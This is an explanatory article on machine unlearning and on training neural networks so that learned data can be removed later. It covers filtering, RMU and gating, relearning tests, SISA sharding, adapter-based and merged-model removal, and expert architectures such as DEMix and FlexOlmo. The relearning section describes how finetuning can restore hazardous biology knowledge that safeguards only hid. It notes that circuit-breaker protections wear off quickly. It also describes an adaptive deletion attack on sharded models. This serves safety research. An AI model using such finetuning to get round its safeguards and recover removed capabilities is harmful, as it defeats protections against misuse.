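# Training neural networks so that parts of what they learn can be removed later

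## What it means to remove something a network has learned

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model. The model is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The reason to remove something usually arises after training, when a person asks a company to erase her records, a publisher withdraws its articles, or a developer finds that a model can give users dangerous information about viruses.

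Such requests are hard to meet because ordinary training spreads what the network learns from each text over many weights. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model has no equivalent of the database row an engineer can delete to remove a record. Designers can instead plan for removal before training starts. They set aside a group of weights (a module) and arrange training so that the influence of certain data runs through it. They can later ablate the module, which means setting its weights or activations to zero. The networks researchers have built this way range from collections of models, each trained on a share of the data, to language models with neurons reserved for single sources of text. Whether any of them succeeds depends on what counts as removal, and that question has a clear answer for very simple models.

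### A model from which removal is easy

Suppose a model does nothing but average the weekly hours of exercise that five people report. Their answers are 4, 8, 6, 10 and 12, so the model stores the sum, 40, and the count, 5, and outputs 8. If the fifth person withdraws, subtracting her record leaves a sum of 28 and a count of 4. The model then outputs 7, which is exactly the average of the other four answers, and no longer contains any information from hers.

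A table of counts behaves in the same way. A simple spam filter might store, for each word, the number of spam messages that contain it. If "refund" appears in 30 of 100 spam messages and someone deletes one of those 30, the filter's estimate of how often the word appears in spam changes from 30/100 to 29/99. Subtracting one from the count of every other word in that message completes the removal.

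Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang generalised this trick in 2015, in the paper that first formalised unlearning. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) describes their setting as statistical query learning, in which the learning algorithm never handles single records and only requests sums or averages over the whole dataset. To remove a record, one subtracts its term from each stored sum and recomputes the model from the new sums. This works well when the algorithm fixes its sums in advance. Deep learning instead computes a very long chain of sums, in which each result determines the next sum to compute. Deleting a record then changes which later sums are needed as well as the earlier results, so subtraction no longer suffices.

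### Why subtraction fails in a deep network

Training a network repeats one cycle. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output. A loss function measures how wrong the output is. In the backward pass, the computer works out the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Then each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

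θ(t+1) = θ(t) − β ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and β for the step size. The last term makes removal difficult because the gradient depends on θ(t), and therefore on every record used in earlier steps.

Subtracting a record's logged contribution may not give the same weight as training without that record. For example, if a weight starts at 0 and each record moves it halfway towards the record's own value, a record of 4 moves it to 2, and a record of 8 then moves it from 2 to 5. Subtracting the first record's contribution of 2 leaves 3, but training only on the second record would have moved the weight from 0 to 4. The second record moved the weight by 3 instead of 4 because the first had already moved it closer to 8.

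A little algebra solves this toy case but not a network with many layers, where the training steps depend on each other non-linearly. Melamed and her co-authors study about the simplest network with this problem. Each neuron in its middle layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. When a neuron outputs zero for an example, that example does not update it. So if an early record pushes a neuron's sum below zero for a certain kind of input, it changes which neurons all later inputs of that kind will train. After millions of steps, the only general way to find out what the network would have been without the record is to train it again without that record.

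Melamed and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient ascent (a step that raises the loss on one record) can bring this network close to the kind of solution that retraining would reach. The proof assumes that the records, as vectors, are nearly orthogonal, meaning they hardly overlap. This assumption removes most of the difficulty, because a step on one record then barely interferes with steps on the others. It does not fit English sentences, which overlap a great deal.

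Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of dozens of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network with thousands of neurons that processes each token position separately. The numbers a network computes during a forward pass are called activations. Each token has a list of activations, called the hidden state, that passes from block to block, and each block adds its results to it. Most designs for removable training set aside some of the MLP neurons, sometimes along with a few attention heads.

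Knowledge to be removed is entangled with knowledge to be kept when both depend on the same weights. Some of this entanglement arises because nothing in the training procedure favors keeping the two apart, and some because the subjects themselves overlap. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the knowledge needed to manufacture vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons. A better architecture may reduce the entanglement that comes from training, but it is much less clear that any architecture can separate facts that belong to both subjects.

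### Exact and approximate removal

The training data is divided into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. The retrained model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and it is the standard for judging removal.

Training involves chance, in the initial weights and in the order of the data, so two retrained models will differ. Removal therefore doesn't have to produce one particular set of weights. It is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a retrained model, meaning that each possible outcome is as likely after removal as after retraining. Subtracting a value from an average meets this standard trivially, as does discarding the network and retraining.

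Approximate removal allows a small gap, and the usual way to bound the gap borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let U be the model after removal and R the retrained model. For every set S of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

Pr(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R ∈ S) + δ

Pr(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(U ∈ S) + δ

No outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small leftover probability δ. If ε and δ are both zero, removal is exact. Suppose 20% of models retrained without a record answer a question about it correctly, by luck or inference. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of models that answer correctly after removal must be between about 18% and 22.2%. An observer who sees a correct answer therefore learns almost nothing about whether the record was ever in the training data.

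Nobody can currently issue such a guarantee for large networks. Prenkaj et al. call the certificates impractical for language models, and Melamed et al. find the criterion often too stringent. Testing it empirically would require estimating the distribution of retrained models, which means retraining many times, and removal is meant to avoid retraining. Most work on language models therefore uses "approximate" in a looser sense. A method counts as approximate removal if the model scores about as a retrained model would on a few tests, without specifying ε or δ.

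### Who wants what removed

The classic case is removing a single record. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and California has a comparable privacy law. Concern about personal data in models has some technical basis, since attackers have extracted private training data from models' outputs and weights. For a single record, a model retrained without it is exactly the right standard, because a person has no remaining complaint if the company would have produced the same model without their data. Average scores are little help in checking removal here, because one record among millions hardly changes them.

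A source is an identifiable origin of data, such as a document, a website or a data owner. Copyright disputes and expired licences lead to requests to remove a source. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) sensibly treats copyright, privacy and hazardous knowledge as separate settings with separate test datasets. A newspaper publisher can ask that its articles stop contributing to a model, but a model retrained without them may still have learned about the same events from other newspapers, and that knowledge should remain.

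A developer who wants to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to enhance pathogens, cares about what the model can do, not which documents taught it. The forget set becomes a guess about which texts carry the knowledge. Such knowledge is usually dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both harm and benefit. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the standard test for it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that border on weapons knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. They also suggest giving the public the restricted model and giving approved virologists and security researchers the full one. Roland and colleagues go further and want a different set of capabilities for each group of users. For them, a part that an operator can switch off and on again is more useful than permanent deletion.

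Finally, a developer may want to remove a behaviour, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. It is doubtful that removing data is the right way to do this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare their success in keeping biological knowledge out of a model with earlier attempts to keep out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate. They speculate that models learn precise facts from a small subset of documents, while a tendency requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without any particular text. If that is right, a behaviour has no well-defined forget set, and confining the influence of chosen documents would do little to make it removable.

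### Data filtering

The most direct alternative to removal is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted data out before training starts. If the filter is perfect, the result is the model that retraining without that data would produce. O'Brien and his co-authors tested how well filtering works with imperfect filters, using language models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter works in up to two stages. The first flags every document that contains at least two technical terms from a list of 6,178, which another language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. On a test set that included ordinary web text, the word list alone reached 98% recall at 44% precision, meaning it caught 98 of every 100 documents on the target topics, but more than half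 of the documents it flagged were about something else. (*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) attributes these figures to a classifier, but they belong to the word list.) In the strictest setting, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training.

Filtering still worked well. On questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark, asked without showing the answer options, the ordinary model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered model scored 24.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The average score on four tests of general ability fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. On a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, the filtered model still scored about 35%, so it had kept some knowledge or some skill at eliminating wrong answers. It could also use dangerous information that a user placed in the prompt.

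Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The training run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, even for these modest models, and has to be repeated if the developer changes their mind about the data. A developer who wants five versions with different knowledge has to train five models. Filtering also requires someone to decide in advance whether to keep each document, and mistakes either discard useful text or let in the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. Designs with removable parts are meant to come close to a filtered model without a separate training run for each version, and some are also meant to tolerate documents that were missed (the measurements are in "Selective gradient masking: removal when labels are incomplete").

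### Unlearning after training

The other alternative is to change the weights of an ordinary trained model to reduce the influence of the forget set. Two losses measure the effect. For a language model, the loss on a text is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token predicted with probability 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.69, and one predicted with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The forget loss is this average on held-out text of the unwanted kind, and it should rise. The retain loss is the same average on text of the wanted kind, and it should not change. Most methods minimise a weighted sum of one term that worsens performance on the forget set and another that preserves performance on the retain set.

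A score for forgetting means little without a score for general usefulness, and vice versa. In tests by Prenkaj and colleagues on a benchmark of invented facts, two established methods scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting on a Llama model, but the model's general usefulness fell to zero. It scored well on forgetting because it could no longer do anything useful.

The crudest way to spoil performance is gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss instead of lowering it. The loss has no upper limit, so the weights can grow without bound and damage the rest of the model, as *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) explains. MaxEnt (for maximum entropy) has a finite goal, which is for the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability on forget text. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) states this as minimising the Kullback–Leibler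 divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the prediction P and the uniform distribution over K tokens. This equals log K − H(P), where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction. Since log K is fixed, minimising the divergence maximises uncertainty. The gradient shrinks as predictions approach uniformity, so progress slows near the end. In one language experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), MaxEnt raised the forget loss from 3.47 to 11.33, while the retain loss rose only from 4.936 to 4.944. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token therefore fell from 1 in 32 to about 1 in 83,000 on forget text, and from 1 in 139 to 1 in 140 on retain text.

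RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on the activations inside the network and leaves the output distribution alone. Li and colleagues introduced it along with their benchmark, under the name CUT. The operator picks one layer and draws a random direction u, a vector of length 1. Training then pushes the layer's activations on forget text towards c·u, where the number c sets how long the target vector is, and holds the activations on retain text near those of a frozen copy of the original model. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives the same account token by token. The quantity to minimise is roughly

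‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + β ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, h₀ the frozen copy's activation and β the weight on preservation. Later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up. The operator also chooses which layers to update, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats that choice as a setting to tune, separate from the choice of target layer. Nothing in the objective asks the remaining layers to lose what they encode about the subject.

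A third family of methods, which includes the recent *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, leaves the original weights alone and adds gates that respond to the input. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* runs the forget set once through the model, takes the hidden states leaving the last four blocks, and selects the coordinates (which the paper calls neurons) whose values vary most across forget examples. Each of the four blocks then gets a small added network that reads the hidden state at every token and multiplies each selected coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers towards 0 on forget text and towards 1 on retain text. Gates that failed to distinguish the two kinds of text would settle at 0.5 under the default setting. On the benchmark of invented facts, they averaged between 0.01 and 0.06 on forget text and between 0.79 and 0.85 on retain text. On questions about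 real people, recall of the forgotten answers fell from 0.532 to 0.048. The selection also suggests some entanglement, since 27% to 59% of the chosen coordinates, depending on the model, would have been chosen from the retain set as well.

Prenkaj and his co-authors conclude that the knowledge is gone, which seems too strong. The method deliberately leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who holds the model can delete the gates and recover the original. That may be acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private and only answers queries. It would not satisfy someone who asked for erasure, because the model that learned from her data still exists.

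### The relearning test

With gates, it is easy to see whether knowledge has been hidden or removed. A method that changes the weights themselves can also hide knowledge without removing it, but this is much harder to detect, because a high forget loss is consistent with either outcome. The relearning test is meant to distinguish the two. The tester finetunes the model (continues its training) on forget data after the removal and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. A little training should restore knowledge that is mostly still in the weights, whereas a model that has lost it has to learn the subject almost from scratch.

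Researchers run the test in two ways. Roland and colleagues finetune on the same 512 sequences of text each time, about half a million tokens, and record the lowest forget loss that the model reaches. Shilov and colleagues count how many forget tokens the model needs before its forget loss returns to the level of an ordinary model. Both measures require a baseline, because any working model can learn from the finetuning data. The natural baseline is a model trained on filtered data, which shows how fast relearning goes when there was little to recover.

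O'Brien and colleagues ran the heaviest version of this test, finetuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on hazardous biology. Their filtered models resisted relearning far better than models treated after training. Existing safeguards of that kind typically fail within a few hundred steps. In a perhaps more telling test, they finetuned the same models on Wikipedia text that wasn't selected for hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions did not rise, but the protection quickly wore off in models treated with circuit breaking, a method that, much like RMU, scrambles the activations on forget text. A model would learn little about enhanced pathogens from general encyclopedia articles, so the knowledge had most likely been in the circuit-broken models' weights all along.

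## Sharded training: retraining only the part that saw the data

Retraining without the forget set ensures that the model keeps no hidden knowledge of it, but it repeats the whole training run to remove even a single record. Sharded training needs less computation because each record is used to train only a small part of the system, and only that part has to be retrained. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, SISA, which is short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training.

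### How SISA works

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 records. It splits them at random into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate network on each shard. The networks exchange nothing during training, so a record in shard 7 can affect only network 7. In ordinary distributed training, by contrast, the machines constantly exchange gradients.

The company then divides each shard into 10 slices of 5,000 records. Network 7 starts from random weights and trains on slice 1. The company saves a copy of the network's weights (a checkpoint), adds slice 2, continues training on both slices, saves another checkpoint, and repeats this until all 10 slices are included. At prediction time, all 20 networks process the input, and the label that the most networks predict becomes the output.

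If someone in slice 6 of shard 7 withdraws, the company deletes her record, loads the checkpoint from the end of step 5, and repeats steps 6 to 10 without her record. The other 19 networks stay unchanged because they were not trained on it. If removal requests don't depend on how the records were randomly assigned, this is exact removal, since the result has the same distribution as retraining the whole collection without her record. But this only makes the result equivalent to another collection of 20 networks, and a single network trained on all the remaining records might perform much better.

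The voting rule also has to be independent of the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight each network's vote, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would itself need retraining whenever one of its own training records had to be removed.

### What a deletion costs

Suppose a network makes the same number of passes through the data at each of R steps. Step j covers j slices, so it costs j units, and all the steps together cost R(R+1)/2. A deletion from slice r lets the company keep steps 1 to r − 1, which are worth r(r−1)/2 units. If the record is equally likely to be in any slice, the average saving is (R²−1)/6 units, and the share of the shard's training that remains to be done is

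1 − [(R²−1)/6] / [R(R+1)/2] = (2R+1)/(3R)

With ten slices, fully training a shard takes 55 units of computation, and the average deletion avoids repeating 16.5 of them. The remaining 70% of the shard's training is 3.5% of the whole system's, since the shard is a twentieth of the system. The retraining required ranges from 18% of the shard's training for a record in the last slice to all of it for a record in the first.

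As R grows, the fraction approaches 2/3, so slicing speeds up the average deletion by at most a factor of 1.5. Most of the saving comes from the shards. Slicing also requires more storage, because 20 networks with ten checkpoints each produce 200 saved sets of weights.

These figures are for one request at a time. A company would probably prefer to collect requests and process them together, and then the advantage disappears quickly. Suppose 60 random requests arrive at once. Each of them misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so the expected number of shards that need retraining is

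20 × (1 − 0.95^60) ≈ 19.1

Checkpoints save only a little retraining, because a typical shard now has three deletions and must be retrained from the earliest one. With ten slices, the expected amount of retraining is about 84% of a full training run. This is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that SISA saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletion requests per shard.

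They argue that this is enough in practice because, judging by figures published by Google, only about one record in a million attracts a deletion request. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard, not on the fraction of records affected. At one request per million records, a company with a billion records would get 1,000 requests, and if it processed them all together, it would need more than 330 shards to save much.

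### Why accuracy falls

Using more shards makes deletion faster but leaves each network less data to learn from. Bourtoule and colleagues measured both effects with 20 shards and 50 slices. Their datasets included shopping records (Purchase), photographs of house numbers (SVHN), ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories), and a smaller version of ImageNet. The speed-ups are relative to retraining a single network once for the whole batch of deletion requests. The second column is calculated from the dataset sizes.

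| Dataset | Records per class in each shard | Requests in the batch | Speed-up | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 6,250 | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN | about 3,000 | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | about 64 | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | about 64 | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true category is among the network's five best guesses. SISA was slower on ImageNet than on Purchase mostly because it had more requests to handle, not because photographs are hard to classify. Each batch of requests was about 0.003% of its dataset, so ImageNet had nearly five times as many requests as Purchase spread over the same 20 shards.

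The accuracy losses are related to how hard the task is. A network trained on 3,000 examples of each digit has plenty of data, but one trained on 64 photographs of each of 1,000 categories tends to overfit, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of those photographs instead of what each category has in common. Voting can correct mistakes that the networks make independently, but it can't make up for something that none of them learned. Averaging the networks' probabilities works better than counting votes because it keeps information about each network's second and third choices. It reduced the average loss in top-5 accuracy on ImageNet from 16.14 points to 11.77.

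The voting contributes to accuracy. In these experiments, SISA was consistently more accurate than a single network trained on only one of the 20 shards, an alternative that takes much less computation.

Starting every network from one that was already trained helped most. Bourtoule and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories, using ten shards. The accuracy loss was then about 4 points in top-1 (the share of first guesses that are right) and less than 1 point in top-5. The networks already had general visual skill, so they had much less to learn from each shard. However, retraining a shard cannot remove an ImageNet photograph from such a system.

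### When people choose deletions after seeing the model

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that real deletion requests aren't random, because they depend on people's wishes and social circles, and people may coordinate them. A company that knows who is likely to leave can sometimes take advantage of this by putting those people's records together in a few small shards, so that it rarely has to retrain the rest. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this on the house-number dataset with three imaginary countries whose residents request deletion at different rates. The company had fewer records to retrain on, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. They also worry about fairness, since groups that a model treats badly may be the most likely to leave, and isolating their data could make its predictions for them worse.

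A more serious problem arises when deletion requests depend on what the company has published. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) call such requests adaptive in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. For instance, security researchers might publish an attack that exposes certain people in the training data, and those people might then ask for their data to be deleted. SISA's guarantee assumes that requests are independent of the random choices made in training, but the published model can reveal those choices, so requests made in response to it may not be independent.

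Gupta and colleagues give a simple example in which sharded training fails because the deletion requests depend on the model's predictions. The dataset contains two copies of each of 300 distinct records, and the 600 copies are dealt at random into three shards. The model for each shard is a lookup table that gives the right label for any record in its shard and a blank for any other. The majority vote is therefore right when the two copies of a record land in different shards, which happens for about 200 of the 300. Someone then looks at the predictions and requests the deletion of both copies of those 200. Although each deletion is carried out correctly, the system gets all of the remaining 100 or so records wrong, because both copies of each are in a single shard. Retraining from scratch would deal the copies again and get about 67 right.

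They also attacked real SISA systems trained on CIFAR-10 and two other sets of small images. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they have trained on, so they guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose network was most confident of its label. They then deleted the records assigned to half of the shards and checked whether those shards' networks had become less accurate than the others. After genuine retraining, those networks should be less accurate half the time, but under SISA the rate was measurably different.

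The remedy is to hide the random choices made in training. The company publishes only predictions, and adds enough noise to the vote that they reveal very little about which shard each record went to. This is differential privacy applied to the randomness of training instead of to people's records. Each prediction still reveals a little, so after a fixed number of predictions the company has to retrain everything with new random choices.

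With a total privacy budget of ε = 0.5, δ at one in a million, and a budget of 0.001 per answer, Gupta and colleagues' formula allows about 2,260 answers between full retrainings. At that noise level, a two-way vote among 20 networks would come out right barely more than half the time even if all 20 agreed. Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorems give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. They did find that modest noise during training defeated their own attack with only a modest loss of accuracy, but a better attack might still succeed.

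A company could avoid the problem by collecting all deletion requests before it publishes anything, but people could then no longer make requests in response to what it publishes. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* gives the example of Bob, whose personal information appears in the output of a final model after the deadline for requests. He has no recourse, whereas a woman who can respond to each release has some.

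### Sharded adapters for language models

Plain SISA is poorly suited to large language models. A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 200 checkpoints would fill 2.8 terabytes, and every answer would require running 20 models. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) both judge it impractical for similar reasons. Most recent work therefore keeps one pretrained model (the base) frozen and shards only the finetuning data.

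The usual tool is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small trainable correction, called an adapter, to each large weight matrix:

W = W₀ + XᵀY

W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and d columns, and X and Y have r rows each. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the adapter has about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Setting X or Y to zero restores the base exactly.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) builds on this with S3T, which trains a separate model for each shard, as SISA does, but assigns the slices to different layers. In the version for Llama 2 7B, a language model with 32 layers, the adapters in the top eight layers train on slice 1. Those adapters then freeze, and the adapters in the next eight layers train on slices 1 and 2, and so on down to the bottom. If a deletion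 request concerns slice 3, the company switches off every adapter trained on slice 3 and keeps the rest, without any retraining.

If slice 1 always came first in training, a deletion from it would switch off every adapter, so S3T trains several sets of adapters on the same slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders are 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341. After a deletion from slice 1, the 2341 set still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If data is then deleted from slice 2, the company changes to the 3412 set, which still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4.

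With five shards of four slices each and no retraining, SISA has no working model left once deletion requests have reached the first slice of every shard, which takes about 46 random requests on average. S3T with four slice orders lasts until requests have reached all 20 slices, which takes about 72. In image experiments with this arrangement, SISA failed after about 40 requests. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, counting the occasional full retraining, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletions as S3T, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long as S3T.

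Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this exact removal because no active weight was trained on the deleted record. This is a weaker guarantee than matching a retrained model. Switching off the adapters for slices 3 and 4 also discards what the other records in those slices contributed, which a retrained model would have kept.

S3T had little effect on quality. The researchers finetuned three Llama models on a standard set of instructions and compared S3T with ordinary finetuning on eight tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary finetuning. The largest loss on any test was 3.3 points, for the 7B model on a test of truthfulness. The losses were small partly because the removable finetuning data added little to begin with. The 13B model had scored 50.5% on MMLU before any finetuning.

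Another approach uses the oldest method in machine unlearning, subtracting from a sum. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, finetune the same base model separately on each user's data, record how much each weight changed, and combine all the changes in one merged model. Because each user's training starts from the same base and uses none of the others' data, subtracting one user's changes leaves exactly what the rest would have produced. To save space, the company stores only the combined changes. When a user leaves, it therefore needs her data one last time to repeat her finetuning, with identical random choices, software and hardware, and subtract the result.

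Merging hundreds of models this way harms accuracy, because different users' data move the same weights in opposite directions. Kuo and colleagues therefore fix a random direction for every weight before training and let each user's data move it only that way. Each user also gets a mask, which records in one bit per weight whether her data moved that weight. The mask selects her part of the merged model when she uses it. The method worked with up to 2,500 merged models. With 500 Twitter users, it came close to the accuracy of training on all the data together, and removal took about 1/250 of the computation.

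The randomness of the directions matters. *Exact and Efficient Unlearning for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2024) instead clusters training examples by meaning and trains one adapter per cluster, which helps because similar examples are easier to learn from in small numbers. But Kuo and colleagues object that the clusters depend on every record, so removing a record could change the grouping. In the worst case, exact removal would mean repeating all of the training.

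The adapters can be small enough for every user to have one. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) stores what the system learns about each user in a separate directory of about 2 to 5 megabytes, which the operator can delete without changing the shared model.

None of these designs removes anything from the base model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that deletion requests never concern pretraining data, and Kuo and colleagues note that exact removal is impossible when the starting model was trained by some other procedure. Suppose a hospital finetunes a language model on patients' notes and one patient asks it to delete hers. The hospital can remove everything the model learned from the notes. But if she once described her illness on a public forum, the base model may have been trained on that post and could still repeat it. Deleting an adapter also doesn't help a newspaper whose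 articles were in the pretraining data, or a developer worried about what the base model learned about viruses.

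## Separate experts for separate data owners: DEMix and FlexOlmo

Sharded adapters make finetuning removable, but a language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining. A designer can make part of that knowledge removable too by giving each body of data its own group of weights inside the network. Many current language models already contain groups of weights called experts, although engineers introduced them to save computation.

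### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer block, every token passes through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that MLP with several smaller or equal-sized ones (the experts) and a router, which picks a few of them for each token. The router is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying row rᵢ by the token's hidden state x gives expert i a score. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and outputs

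y = Σ gᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the gᵢ are positive weights that add up to 1 and grow with the scores. If four experts score 3, 2, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the layer runs only the first two, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The model can therefore have far more weights than it uses on any one token.

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect that everything learned from one newspaper will end up in a single expert, which an engineer could then delete if the newspaper withdrew. The router learns together with the experts and gets no information about where a text came from. It selects experts separately for each token in each block, so one article can update dozens of experts. Developers also usually add a load-balancing rule that spreads tokens across all the experts, because routers otherwise tend to overuse a few.

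The experts do specialise, but often in ways that don't help with removal. Experts in standard models respond more to things like prepositions and punctuation than to subjects such as maths, according to The Decoder's summary of *EMO* (2026) in *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts, by masking experts according to a plan fixed in advance, and found that most of the apparent modularity disappeared.

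The EMO training method encourages experts to specialise by subject. It restricts all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, since a document usually sticks to one subject. In a model with 14 billion weights and 128 experts, the researchers could discard three quarters of the experts and lose only about one percentage point on average across several benchmarks. This helps someone who wants a smaller model for medicine or code. But training still determines which experts process each document, so nobody can promise a publisher that its articles affected only one group of weights.

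### DEMix: one expert per domain

The simplest way to get that guarantee is to fix which experts each document uses instead of letting a router choose. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, sorted their training text into eight domains by source, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. Every block of their model has eight experts, one per domain. During training, each document goes only through its own domain's experts, while the attention heads and the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network) learn from all the documents.

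New text doesn't always come with a label, so at prediction time the model estimates the domain from how well each expert has predicted the text so far:

gⱼ ∝ p(text so far | domain j) · p(domain j)

If the medical expert assigns the text ten times the probability that the news expert does, and the two domains were considered equally likely at first, the medical expert gets ten times the weight. Mixing the experts this way helped on text from outside the eight domains, where using a single expert worked badly.

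Removing a domain means disabling its expert. Gururangan and colleagues compared the resulting model with one they retrained with books in place of the domain. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so higher values mean worse predictions. A perplexity of 18 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 18.

| Domain | All experts active | Domain's expert disabled | Retrained without the domain |
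|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, disabling the expert raised perplexity by 83% of the amount that retraining did. That average flatters the method a little, because the two domains that overshot the retrained model (web pages and news articles) pull it up. For the other six domains the figure is 77%, and for medical papers only 65%. These results come from the smallest model, with 125 million weights in use at a time, and Gururangan and colleagues did not report a relearning test. ("GRAM: one training run, many combinations of capabilities"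 compares DEMix with a later method.)

The remaining gap probably comes from knowledge in the shared weights. The attention heads and embeddings were also trained on the medical papers, and disabling the medical expert does not change them. Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert therefore does not guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the domain.

DEMix can also add a domain later, which matters more for removal. It copies the expert that best fits the new text and trains only the copy. The shared weights stay frozen during this step, so deleting the new expert removes every weight that the new data changed. Adding eight experts this way to the largest DEMix model lowered its average perplexity on eight new domains from 17.0 to 12.5.

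### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo, a whole model based on this principle, at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute. They designed it for data owners who can't hand over their text, such as hospitals, or who might later want it removed from the model.

The process starts with a public model, an ordinary transformer with 7 billion weights that Ai2 trained on 1 trillion tokens of web text. Each owner downloads it to their own machines and replaces the MLP in every block with two experts, both copies of the public MLP. The owner freezes one copy and the attention heads, then trains the other copy on their own data, for 50 billion tokens in Ai2's experiments. The owner sends back the trained expert but not the text it was trained on.

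The frozen copy contributes to the output throughout training, so the new expert learns to complement it. As a result, experts trained alongside the same frozen copy also tend to work well with each other. In a test with four experts, the merged model scored 46.7 on average, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordinated training and 36.9 for the public model.

The router needs a row for each expert, and it normally learns all the rows together from everyone's data. In FlexOlmo, each owner makes their own row. They run a sample of their documents through an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers reflecting its content, and average these lists to get the row's starting values. They then finetune the row along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays fixed. To merge the experts, Ai2 stacks the rows into one matrix.

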